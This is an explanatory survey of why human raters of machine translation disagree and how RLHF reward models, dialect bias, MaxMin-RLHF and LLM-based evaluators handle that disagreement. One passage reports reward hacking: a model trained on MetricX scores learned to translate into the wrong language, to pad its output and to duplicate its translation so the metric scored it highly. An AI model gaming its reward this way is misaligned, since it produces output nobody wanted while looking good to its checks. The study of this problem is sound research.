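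Scores show a similar pattern. Almaghout and colleagues measured how well raters' scores agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. In the 2025 WMT data, agreement between human raters was below this minimum for nearly every language pair and type of text.

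The main exception was English into Egyptian Arabic, for which agreement was above 0.90 on every type of text. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions required raters to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety. Without that rule, some raters might have rewarded an accurate translation in Modern Standard Arabic while others rejected it. A written rule can therefore remove a difference in standards, as long as raters can easily tell when it applies. The high agreement doesn't show that the rule was right, or that the raters would have agreed about subtler faults.

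### Ratings without a settled opinion behind them

All these comparisons assume that a rater has an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none when they give the ratings that developers use for RLHF. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again months later. Many seemed to have no settled view and to answer because someone had asked.

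Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four groups:

- Non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference but has to answer anyway.
- Constructed preferences, which the rater makes up on the spot from whatever happens to stand out.
- Measurement artefacts, where the rater misunderstood the task or didn't read properly.
- Genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and under different wording.

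Ghafouri and colleagues searched a collection of ratings of chatbot answers for cases where the same person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found 44. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each type is among ratings in general, because the researchers chose the cases for their inconsistency and then classified them by judgement.

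A second collection gives a better idea of how often people are inconsistent. Raters scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, and some pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 281 comparisons of such pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

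Such inconsistency can shift the results as well as add noise. Less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may be arithmetic, since a person who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would produce a better model.

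None of these ratings concerned translations, and the problem probably affects judgments of adequacy less. A rater who reads both languages doesn't need a settled preference to see that "tren" doesn't mean "bus". But hardly anyone has a settled view on whether a decent translation of a news story deserves 78 or 85 points. Two raters who both consider it decent may choose those numbers for no particular reason, and then the difference is neither a mistake nor a difference of standard.

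Two raters can each score consistently and still mean different things by the same word. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Likewise, one translator may call an error major only if it changes the meaning, while another does so whenever a reader would have to stop and reread.

### Tests that would tell the causes apart

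An evaluator could look for the cause of a disagreement directly. Slips, gaps in knowledge, tastes and standards should respond differently to four simple tests:

| Test | Slip | Gap in knowledge | Taste | Different standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater judges the same translation again weeks later | Verdict often changes | Verdict stays | Verdict mostly stays | Verdict stays |
| The rater has to give a reason | Finds no good one | Makes a false claim about a word or fact | States a preference | Names a rule, a purpose or a group of readers |
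| The rater has more time | Disagreement shrinks | Little change, unless the rater looks things up | Little change | Little change |
| The rater reads the other person's reason | Withdraws the verdict | Withdraws the verdict | Accepts both versions | Keeps the verdict |

Repeat ratings are the cheapest to collect, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeated items would help. In Zouhar and colleagues' test of contrastive ESA, the average gap was 17 points between two raters and about 10 between one rater's two scores. If the differences follow a bell curve and a rater's inconsistency is independent of the stable differences between raters, the two sources add up when the gaps are squared. Inconsistency then accounts for 10² ÷ 17², or about 35 per cent, of the squared gap between raters. The other 65 per cent comes from something stable, such as a rater's strictness,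 taste or standard, or a tendency to miss the same errors each time. If raters remembered their earlier scores and repeated them, the 10-point gap would understate their inconsistency, and its true share would be larger.

Requiring raters to give reasons would help sort out the stable part of the disagreement. An evaluator can check a claim about readers, such as "A Chilean would think this means a baby", whereas "I'd have put it differently" expresses a preference. The professionals in Popov and colleagues' study wrote a comment for every error, so someone could already sort those comments this way. A written reason isn't always the real one, since a rater who scored a translation low may look for a justification afterwards. Reasons therefore work best alongside the other tests.

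An experimenter could separate the effects of time and training by randomly assigning professionals and other bilingual people to spend either about 30 seconds or six minutes on each translation, with the same instructions, method and hourly pay. If the bilingual people found nearly as many errors as the professionals when they had six minutes, the official raters' main problem would have been haste. If the professionals still found many more, and could convince the others that these were errors, training would matter too. Popov and colleagues wanted one set of raters to use every method under controlled conditions, but couldn't afford it.

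Of the four tests, only discussion reliably identifies a gap in knowledge. The lay raters who accept "consideración" would give the same verdict next month or after an hour's thought, and would change it only if somebody explained the legal term.

People may also give way in a discussion because the other person has a diploma or argues more forcefully. To reduce this, the evaluator could pass on written reasons without names or job titles and have each rater give a new score in private. A rater who changes the score should say which fact or argument led to the change. "I didn't know it was a legal term" is good evidence that the first score was a mistake, while "she seemed very sure" isn't.

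An evaluator could run all four tests on a few hundred segments instead of a whole competition. The sample should include segments on which the raters agree as well as segments on which they disagree, because a whole panel can share the same gap in knowledge.

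## What training on human feedback does to the disagreement

After running those tests, an evaluator may know that two raters disagree because one is Cuban and the other Mexican. Training a single reward model on both people's choices discards that information. The model still favours one side, and which side depends partly on details unrelated to whose standard suits the text.

### How choices become a reward

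Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a number, r, and turns two of these numbers into the chance that a rater picks output A over output B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If A and B have the same reward, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2.

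For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

Suppose 60 raters out of 100 pick translation A over translation B. The loss is smallest when the reward model gives A a 60 per cent chance of being picked, which means scoring it about 0.41 higher than B. Training would produce the same reward model if the raters were split between two standards, with 60 always picking A and 40 always picking B, or if all 100 shared one standard but could hardly tell the translations apart and each picked A six times in ten.

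The reward model's only inputs are the source text and the translation, so it can't account for who the rater is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context", its term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's tiredness and understanding of the instructions are hidden context too. Unlike standard RLHF, jury learning avoids the problem by making the rater an input.

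### A vote on three words for a bus

Suppose 60 per cent of the raters are Cuban and 40 per cent Mexican, and they compare translations of "The bus is late" two at a time. Both groups like "autobús" almost as much as their own word, and neither likes the other group's word at all. The table shows how much each group values each word, then the sum of the word's win rates against the other two.

| Word | Value to Cubans (60%) | Value to Mexicans (40%) | Average value | Summed win rates, consistent raters | Summed win rates, noisy raters |
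|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guagua | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| autobús | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| camión | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.84 |

Consistent raters always pick the word they value more. Every Cuban then picks "guagua" over "autobús" and every Mexican picks "autobús", so "guagua" wins 60 per cent of those comparisons. It also wins 60 per cent against "camión", so its two win rates add up to 1.2. The reward model that best fits these choices gives "guagua" about 0.27, "autobús" 0 and "camión" −0.27. "Guagua" ranks first, although "autobús" has by far the highest average value and would suit everybody.

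Reinforcement learning then widens the gap. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal model multiplies each translation's original probability by e^(reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If the model began by using the three words equally often, with β at 1 it would end up writing "guagua" 43 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1 it would do so 93 per cent of the time, although only 60 per cent of raters preferred the word.

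The last column of the table assumes that raters are noisy, and that each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to that person's own values. A Cuban rater values "guagua" and "autobús" almost equally, so now picks "guagua" over "autobús" only 52 per cent of the time, but picks it over "camión" 73 per cent of the time. "Autobús" wins overall, because how often people choose a word now reflects how strongly they prefer it.

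Careful raters therefore produce the worse outcome here, judged by average value. If all raters are equally noisy, "guagua" wins only when Cubans pick it over "autobús" more than about seven times in eight. If a Cuban always picks "guagua", the reward model can't learn from those choices that "autobús" was a close second.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

The summed win rates are the scores given by the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. "Guagua" gets 2 points from 60 per cent of voters, an average of 1.2 per voter. "Autobús" gets 1 point from every voter, and "camión" gets 2 points from 40 per cent, an average of 0.8.

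Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model always ranks outputs by their Borda count when there is hidden context. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any number. One can see why the result holds by asking where the loss stops falling. At that point, for each output, the win rates that the formula predicts against all the others must add up to the actual ones, or else a small change in the output's reward would still reduce the loss. An output with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance against every rival, so the output with the highest total must also have the highest reward. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the order.)

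*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more broadly from such results that every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a rule for making collective decisions. Developers who use these methods are therefore applying such a rule, even if they never thought about voting. One such rule, the Borda count, has some odd properties.

A candidate with no chance of winning can change the winner. Suppose the developer adds "ómnibus", which both groups like less than "autobús" but more than the other group's word. "Autobús" beats "ómnibus" in every comparison, so its total rises to 2.0. "Guagua" beats it only in the Cubans' comparisons and rises to 1.8. The winner changes from "guagua" to "autobús", though nobody has changed their mind about either. In RLHF the candidates are usually whatever the model wrote, so the reward partly depends on which weak translations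 were included.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the Mexicans pretend to prefer "autobús" to "camión", "autobús" rises to a total of 1.4 and beats "guagua", which the Mexicans wanted to avoid. The Borda count can therefore fail to choose a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other one head to head, since "guagua" still beats both rivals by 60 to 40. Paid raters who judge thousands of unrelated segments probably don't plan like this, but volunteers who want a model to use their own dialect might.

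### When the reward ranks translations correctly

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks outputs by their average value, as most developers would probably hope, if raters disagree only because of random noise. The noise must be independent and follow the same pattern for every output. Slips fit this description fairly well. A tired rater is about as likely to undervalue one good translation as another, so the errors cancel out.

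The condition fails for the bus, because a Cuban who values "guagua" more than the average rater does also values "camión" less. The cause of the disagreement therefore affects what the training produces as well as how to interpret it. A single reward summarizes the raters' views reasonably well if they differ only through mistakes, but if they apply different standards, it may rank first a translation that most of them could have improved on while giving up almost nothing.

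No algorithm could fix this in general from comparisons alone. Suppose both groups valued "autobús" at 0.1 instead of 0.9. Consistent raters would make the same choices, since it would still be everyone's second choice, but its average value would fall from the highest to the lowest. An algorithm given only the choices would return the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Asking raters for scores, as WMT does, avoids the problem to the extent that a 90 from a Cuban means the same as a 90 from a Mexican.

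Average value isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so it learns to leave the grant out. This saves most users a little time but does serious harm to the students who needed to know about the grant. Averaging would protect those students, but it would also let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

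A developer can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of values for each output instead of one number, then calculated how much of the variation in value was due to differences between outputs. They used conversations with a chatbot, with some raters judging helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness data, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data and 53 per cent for the two combined. The drop was evidence of a clash of standards, found without any record of which instructions each rater had followed. Careless rating would also lower the figure, so a low value is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause.

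### Who the raters have been

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives an early and fairly detailed account of the people whose judgments trained a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing website Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful outputs. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. More than 96 per cent of the material was in English.

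Pairs of these raters agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. Pairs in a second group, hired without the test, agreed on 77.3 per cent. The paper calls such rates quite high, but very different situations could produce them. With two possible answers per comparison, we would expect 72.6 per cent agreement if everybody shared a standard and slipped about one time in six, or if nobody slipped and one rater in six always preferred the opposite output.

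An earlier OpenAI project on summarising texts measured its raters against the researchers' own judgement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters agreed with the researchers about 73 per cent of the time and with one another about as often. On a subset of the data, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Condorcet's formula would give 81 per cent for three independent raters, so the raters seem to have shared some of their disagreements with the researchers. The researchers agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed.

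Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) report in *Rejected Dialects* that little information is available about who annotates the data behind most reward models, beyond some documentation of open datasets, technical reports on models and general surveys of online workers. A customer who wants to know whether Cubans or Mexicans shaped a model's Spanish therefore often can't find out. The customer can still test how the reward model or the finished system treats each variety.

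### How reward models treat a dialect

Mire and colleagues ran such a test on 17 reward models, using African American English (which they call African American Language). They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test set, each with a better and a worse reply. A program rewrote the prompts and replies in the dialect, using grammar and pronunciation rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. The meaning was supposed to stay the same, so a reward model should still have scored the better reply higher.

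All 17 reward models did this less often in the dialect. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points and by as much as 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but to a reply that revealed a number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared how the reward models scored the same text in the two varieties. On the machine-converted text, all 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English. On 2,365 pairs that people had written, mostly from social media, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect, and two showed no significant difference.

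The first result could be due to the conversion rather than the dialect itself. In an earlier check, students who spoke the dialect rated texts from the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model that penalises stilted writing would give such text a low score even if it did not penalise the dialect. The human-written pairs avoid this problem, but they came without prompts, and reward models normally score replies to prompts. The evidence for a general preference for mainstream English is therefore weaker than the first result suggests. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem, because both replies went through the same conversion, but it also depends on converted text.

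A more recent study found no consistent preference. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the ten gave the two versions significantly different scores, but which version scored higher depended on the task. On average, the standard version scored higher for problems about algorithms, and the dialect version for problems in logic and planning. The differences were small. Further training could also reverse the preference. A reward model based on one version of Llama 8B favoured the standard on average, while one based on the version trained to follow instructions favoured the dialect.

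Yang also scored single words and word fragments without any context. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts. A developer who checked a reward model with a list of dialect words might conclude that it treats the dialect well, and miss the penalties it gives some whole passages.

Yang changed only the wording of the question, while Mire and colleagues also changed the replies, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, the two studies suggest that rewards change with dialect even when the meaning stays the same, in ways a developer can't predict without testing. They give little support to the claim that reward models always give the dialect lower scores.

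Neither study concerns translation. If the results carry over, a translation model trained on such rewards could learn to handle some dialect sentences badly because the reward was less reliable for them. Whether a model should reply to dialect in the standard language is a separate question. All 17 of Mire and colleagues' reward models gave higher scores to mainstream replies when the prompt was in the dialect, but the paper cites a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot as less desirable when it used the dialect. Those speakers should decide what they want from a reply, but presumably they all want the model to understand the question.

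### Training on an automatic metric

A developer training a translation model can use an automatic metric as the reward instead of collecting preferences. This costs less, and if the metric needs no reference translation, it works in any language that has text to translate. The reward then reflects the standard of the people whose ratings trained the metric, but the model can also reward-hack by learning to raise its score without translating better.

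*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on a metric's scores can lead it to translate most texts into the wrong language. The researchers trained LLaMAX, a language model that covers about a hundred languages, on texts that had no reference translations. The model wrote eight translations of each text, MetricX scored them, and the training made the model more likely to produce those that scored above the average of the eight. The share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67 per cent before training to 92.43 per cent afterwards.

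MetricX compares meanings, and a Korean translation of an English sentence can match its meaning perfectly even if the user asked for Chinese. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a Korean translation of a sentence about gymnastics got a good score from MetricX and 97.9 out of 100 from xCOMET, another metric. A model can also raise its score by paraphrasing the English source in English or by adding sentences that aren't in the source.

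MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and when there is one, the reference comes after the translation in its input. In preliminary experiments, a small model learned to exploit this by writing its translation twice. The metric treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched exactly, and gave a high score. The small model did this in every case, though larger models did not. No human rater would accept the repetition, so the problem isn't that the model was trained to follow the wrong raters.

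Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. If a program detects that the translation is in the wrong language, the reward is −25, the worst possible MetricX score. Otherwise, the reward is the MetricX score plus 20 times a measure of how well the words of the source and translation line up. Suppose a source has 10 words, its translation has 15, and 9 pairs of words match. The matches cover 9/15 of the translation and 9/10 of the source, and F1 combines these into 0.72, which adds 14.4 points. F1 falls when padding leaves unmatched words in the translation or omissions leave them in the source.

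| | Before training | MetricX alone | With language check | With both checks | Human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 | 62 |

Training on the repaired reward produced better translations. Human raters preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in 42 per cent of cases from Azerbaijani into Portuguese, with 34 per cent ties, and in 51 per cent from English into Kannada, with 39 per cent ties.

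The repairs also have a standard built in. Counting matching words favours translations that follow the source closely, so it could penalise a free but correct paraphrase like the one that Freitag and colleagues' professionals ranked third. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 20, the overlap with references improved but the MetricX and xCOMET scores mostly got worse, so they had to decide which measure to believe. They chose 20 by relying on the overlap, which is harder to exploit but rewards the wording of whoever wrote the references. The language check can't help choose between "guagua" and "camión", because both are Spanish.

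*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that evaluating the finished system with a different metric is enough to catch such problems. The study didn't use metrics as rewards, but it tested two milder uses, choosing training data and choosing the best of 20 candidate translations. In both, each metric favoured the system built with it. Using COMET to choose among English-to-Chinese translations raised the average COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered the score on chrF, an overlap metric, from 43.2 to 39.8.

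Related metrics shared part of the distortion, presumably because developers train them on similar data. Pombal and colleagues also found that the rise in COMET scores overstated the improvement that human raters saw. Agreement between two neural metrics is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved if one of the metrics was used to build it. For the same reason, the human comparisons are better evidence for Liu and colleagues' method than the gains they report on MetricX and xCOMET.

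Using metrics as rewards thus adds a further problem to the one with the Borda count, because it can produce translations that nobody wanted. A reward model trained on preferences may settle a real disagreement in an odd way, but at least some raters wanted the result.

### Protecting the group that is worst off

One proposed remedy is to keep a separate reward for each group of raters and train the model for whichever group is doing worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed this method from the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. It doesn't require anyone to record which group a rater belongs to:

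1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of its own raters, then repeats the second and third steps until the groups settle.
4. At each step of reinforcement learning, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for drifting too far.

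To show why a single reward is not enough, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, play raters from two groups with different preferences. They trained one reward model on everybody's choices, and measured how often it agreed with each group:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
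| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in the reward model's agreement with the minority had happened by the time the minority made up a third of the raters. When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the model agreed with it less often than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the gap between the single reward and a group's own reward has a minimum size, which grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive.

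MaxMin-RLHF served the minority better than training on a single reward did. On one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model to the original 57.5 per cent of the time when judging for the majority group and 60 per cent when judging for the minority. For a model trained on a single reward, with the groups at a ratio of 10 to 1, the figures were 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, and a language model acted as both raters and judge. The two groups were distinct by design, and the program soon assigned every simulated rater to the correct one. Real raters, such as a Cuban who edits a magazine in Madrid, may be harder to sort.

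Given the true values, the method produces a sensible translation of "bus". "Guagua" is worth 0 to Mexicans and "camión" is worth 0 to Cubans, while "autobús" is worth 0.9 to both groups, so "autobús" has the highest minimum. Mixing in some "guagua" would help the Cubans a little and hurt the Mexicans a lot. The method picks "autobús" whatever the sizes of the groups, so nobody has to decide how many Cubans to hire.

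In practice, the program has to learn the values from raters' choices, which is again a problem when raters are consistent. If Cubans always pick "guagua" over "autobús" and "autobús" over "camión", the reward model for Cubans will space the three words' rewards evenly, and the one for Mexicans will do the same in reverse order. By these rewards, "autobús" is no better for the worst-off group than tossing a coin between "guagua" and "camión". Training to raise that group's reward would therefore not change a model that started out using the three words equally often.

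The zero point of each group's reward also affects the result. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the Mexicans' rewards would fit their choices just as well with 1 added to each. "Guagua" would then be worth 1 to both groups, while "autobús" would be worth 0.9 to the Cubans and 1.9 to the Mexicans. The method would pick "guagua", because the Cubans would now look worse off with "autobús". InstructGPT's developers set the zero point so that sample answers written by their raters had an average reward of 0. With two groups, a developer needs such a rule for each, and the choice of rule can decide which group looks worse off.

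The results also depend on whether a good compromise exists. If both groups valued "autobús" at only 0.4, a model that wrote "guagua" half the time and "camión" the other half would give each group an average of 0.5. The mixture would therefore score higher than "autobús" under MaxMin-RLHF, even though readers would get the other group's word half the time. When the user's country is known, steering the model towards that country's word is better for everyone than either compromise.

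The method also protects groups that are mistaken, because it sorts raters by their choices, not their reasons. In the dispute over "consideración", a single reward would favour the nine lay raters over the two lawyers. MaxMin-RLHF would weight the two groups equally and use each side's term half the time, so half the contracts would still contain the wrong one. A developer who knows the lawyers are right should train on their choices alone.

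## Whether a machine can itself count as the expert

A program trained only on lawyers' choices would judge contracts much as those lawyers do. If it agreed with them as closely as they agree with one another, a company could reasonably use it when no lawyer had time. But that agreement would give the company little reason to trust the program over a lawyer when the two conflict.

### Machines that match human raters

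General-purpose language models have quickly become better judges of translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that in WMT's 2025 competition for evaluators, they ranked whole translation systems well, but metrics that use references did better on single segments. By 2026 the best language models led on both. *Hy-MT3* (2026), in which the Chinese company Tencent presents its translation models, reproduces the results for eight language pairs. The gap between an evaluator's scores for two translations of the same text correlated with the gap between people's scores at 0.74 for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.61 for COMET-22. WMT's raters changed their method between the two years, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

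Smaller models may be enough to rank translation systems. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human rankings better than older neural metrics did, and better than human raters agreed with one another.

Tencent also compared its evaluator, TransRubric, with ten professional annotators who specialised in English. Each annotator scored three translations of 217 Chinese or English texts. Translation experts then revised the ten scores for each translation and averaged them to make an answer key. TransRubric picked the same translation as the key from a pair 59.9 per cent of the time. It did better than seven of the ten annotators, whose average was 54.7 per cent, even though the key was based on their scores. Neither figure is far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

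Tencent's claim that TransRubric is more stable than people is weaker. The standard deviation of a translation's scores averaged 15.6 points for the annotators and 3.3 for TransRubric. But the human scores came from ten people, while the machine's came from ten runs of one program. A program that made the same mistake every time would have a standard deviation of zero.

### What "expert-level" means for ORBIT

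*Beyond Prompts* makes the most detailed case for machines. Its researchers, at the Russian technology company Yandex and HSE University, built a family of evaluators called ORBIT. They took 300 English segments from WMT's 2024 and 2025 competitions, favouring hard ones, and two Russian translations of each. Three professionals marked the errors in every translation using the slow RATE method, which in-house evaluators without translation training also used. The researchers also had the marks of WMT's official raters. The professionals took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the in-house evaluators 5, while official raters of English–Russian translations took about 68 seconds in 2025.

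The simplest version of ORBIT sends one prompt to one language model. The prompt contains a short description of the task and two sample translations whose errors professionals had marked and agreed on. The model returns a list of errors, with separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A larger version sends the prompt to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then has Claude merge the three reports.

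To measure performance, the researchers used two professionals' marks on each translation as answer keys. They compared the third professional's marks with each key and averaged the results, then did the same for the other raters and the machines. Two marks matched if they shared at least one character.

| | Errors in the keys found | Marks that matched the keys | F1 (out of 100) | Pairs ranked as in the keys, by total error penalty |
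|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third professional | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 75.3% |
| In-house evaluators, two translations at once | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8 | 68.0% |
| Official WMT raters | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6 | 42.7% |
| ORBIT, GPT-5.4 only | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7 | 67.0% |
| ORBIT, three models | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1 | 69.3% |

"Expert-level" therefore means that ORBIT's marks agreed with those of two professionals at least as well as a third professional's did. The three-model version found 82 per cent of the serious errors in the keys, while the professional found 65 per cent. It also matched the professional at choosing the more accurate translation in a pair (67.7 against 67.3 per cent) and the more fluent one (73.7 against 70.0). It did worse at ranking translations by total error penalty, where it only slightly outperformed the in-house evaluators.

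The lead in finding errors also depends on what counts as a match. If marks earn credit in proportion to how much they overlap, the professional's F1 falls to about 40, while single-model versions of ORBIT score 39.6 with Gemini and 36.8 with Claude. Those models tend to highlight longer passages than professionals do. If two marks match whenever they describe the same error, regardless of their boundaries, the three-model version leads again, by 56.4 to 53.1. However, GPT-5.4 judged those matches, and it had also produced some of the marks.

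ORBIT saves a lot of money under any of these rules. For 10,000 segments, the researchers estimate a cost of $48,920 for one professional's marks, $6,500 for an in-house evaluator's and $1,720 for the three-model version of ORBIT. One-model versions cost between $20 and $385. The paper's summary describes ORBIT as roughly twenty times cheaper than professionals, but by these figures the three-model version is 28 times cheaper. It is only about four times cheaper than in-house evaluators. The estimates leave out the cost of recruiting and training people, which would widen the gap, but ORBIT also needs professionals to write its examples and check its results.

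The researchers then tried ORBIT on five other language pairs without changing its Russian examples. The three-model version agreed with one human rater's marks better than a second rater did for English–German, Chinese–English and Czech–German. It did worse for English–Italian and very slightly worse for English–Chinese. "Expert-level" doesn't accurately describe these comparisons, because the Czech, Italian and Chinese marks came from WMT's quick ESA ratings.

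### A standard inherited from the raters

A program can agree with experts more than they agree with one another without being a better judge than they are. Suppose a translation has ten passages that a professional might mark, and each professional marks five of them at random. On average, two professionals share 2.5 marks, which gives an F1 of 50. A program that marks all ten passages includes all five of any professional's marks, but only half of its own marks match, so its F1 is 67. The program is a better judge than any of the professionals if all ten passages are real errors, but too strict if five are merely phrases that some people dislike, and its F1 is the same either way.

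The English–Italian result shows how much a machine's score depends on the raters. The three-model ORBIT found 70 per cent of the errors that the Italian rater marked, but only 10.5 per cent of ORBIT's marks matched the rater's, and the rest counted as false alarms. *Beyond Prompts* attributes such low figures to how few errors ESA raters mark. In the Russian data, the official ESA raters found only an eighth of the errors that a professional marked, so many of ORBIT's apparent false alarms in Italian may be real errors, but nobody can tell from the score whether they are.

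The examples in the prompt also reflect the standard of whoever marked them. In an earlier experiment with GPT-5.2, adding examples marked by WMT's raters lowered the average F1 from 39.3 to 37.0. Two examples that professionals had agreed on, chosen to cover most kinds of error, raised it to 44.8. Because professionals also wrote the answer keys, these scores can't justify trusting professionals, though they are a sensible reason to use the professionals' examples if one already does.

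Competitions have the same limitation. WMT26 (2026) has programs find translation errors and calls the marks derived from its human raters the "ground-truth error spans". A program would lose points for highlighting a real error that the raters had missed. The organisers need some answer key, and this one rewards programs that are useful substitutes for the raters, but a program can't use it to show that the raters were wrong.

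Certificates for human translators are circular in much the same way, and the remedy there was to check a translator's reasons. A machine's objection deserves the same consideration as a translator's if somebody can check the reason for it.

### When automatic rankings and people disagree

WMT's automatic rankings in 2025 were misleading about which system was best. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. When professional annotators scored the translations, it did considerably worse than the top systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall. The automatic evaluation had included a language-model judge, so the mistake wasn't confined to older metrics.

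Before the human results were ready, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking might be biased towards systems that re-rank, meaning that they produce several translations and keep the one an automatic metric scores highest. They called the human evaluation more reliable and said it would replace the automatic ranking.

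Kanojia and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2026, when they used metrics to choose among candidate translations. Where their program had kept a candidate from one of the most advanced models, human raters scored their entry about as high as the strongest systems. Where it hadn't, the entry scored up to 17 points lower than those systems on a scale from 0 to 100. Their check on the previous year's data suggests why. On 1,409 paragraphs, they compared the metrics' scores with people's for the translations that people had scored highest. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Some weakness is inevitable because these translations averaged 94 points, which left little variation to predict, but a program that picks the best of several good translations has to work in this range.

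Another disagreement in 2026 was about human translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes FACET, an evaluator that looks for errors in several passes. FACET ranked human-corrected machine translations first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people made from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper suggests that FACET may favor polished text over first drafts, but leaves the question to human judgment.

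When Kanojia and colleagues recomputed the human results, translations made from scratch came first. This counts against FACET's low ranking of them, though the comparison is rough because FACET ranked systems within each language pair, while Kanojia and colleagues combined the pairs. A low rank for human translators isn't absurd in itself, since human judges in 2025 placed human translations among the statistically tied leaders for only six of 15 language pairs.

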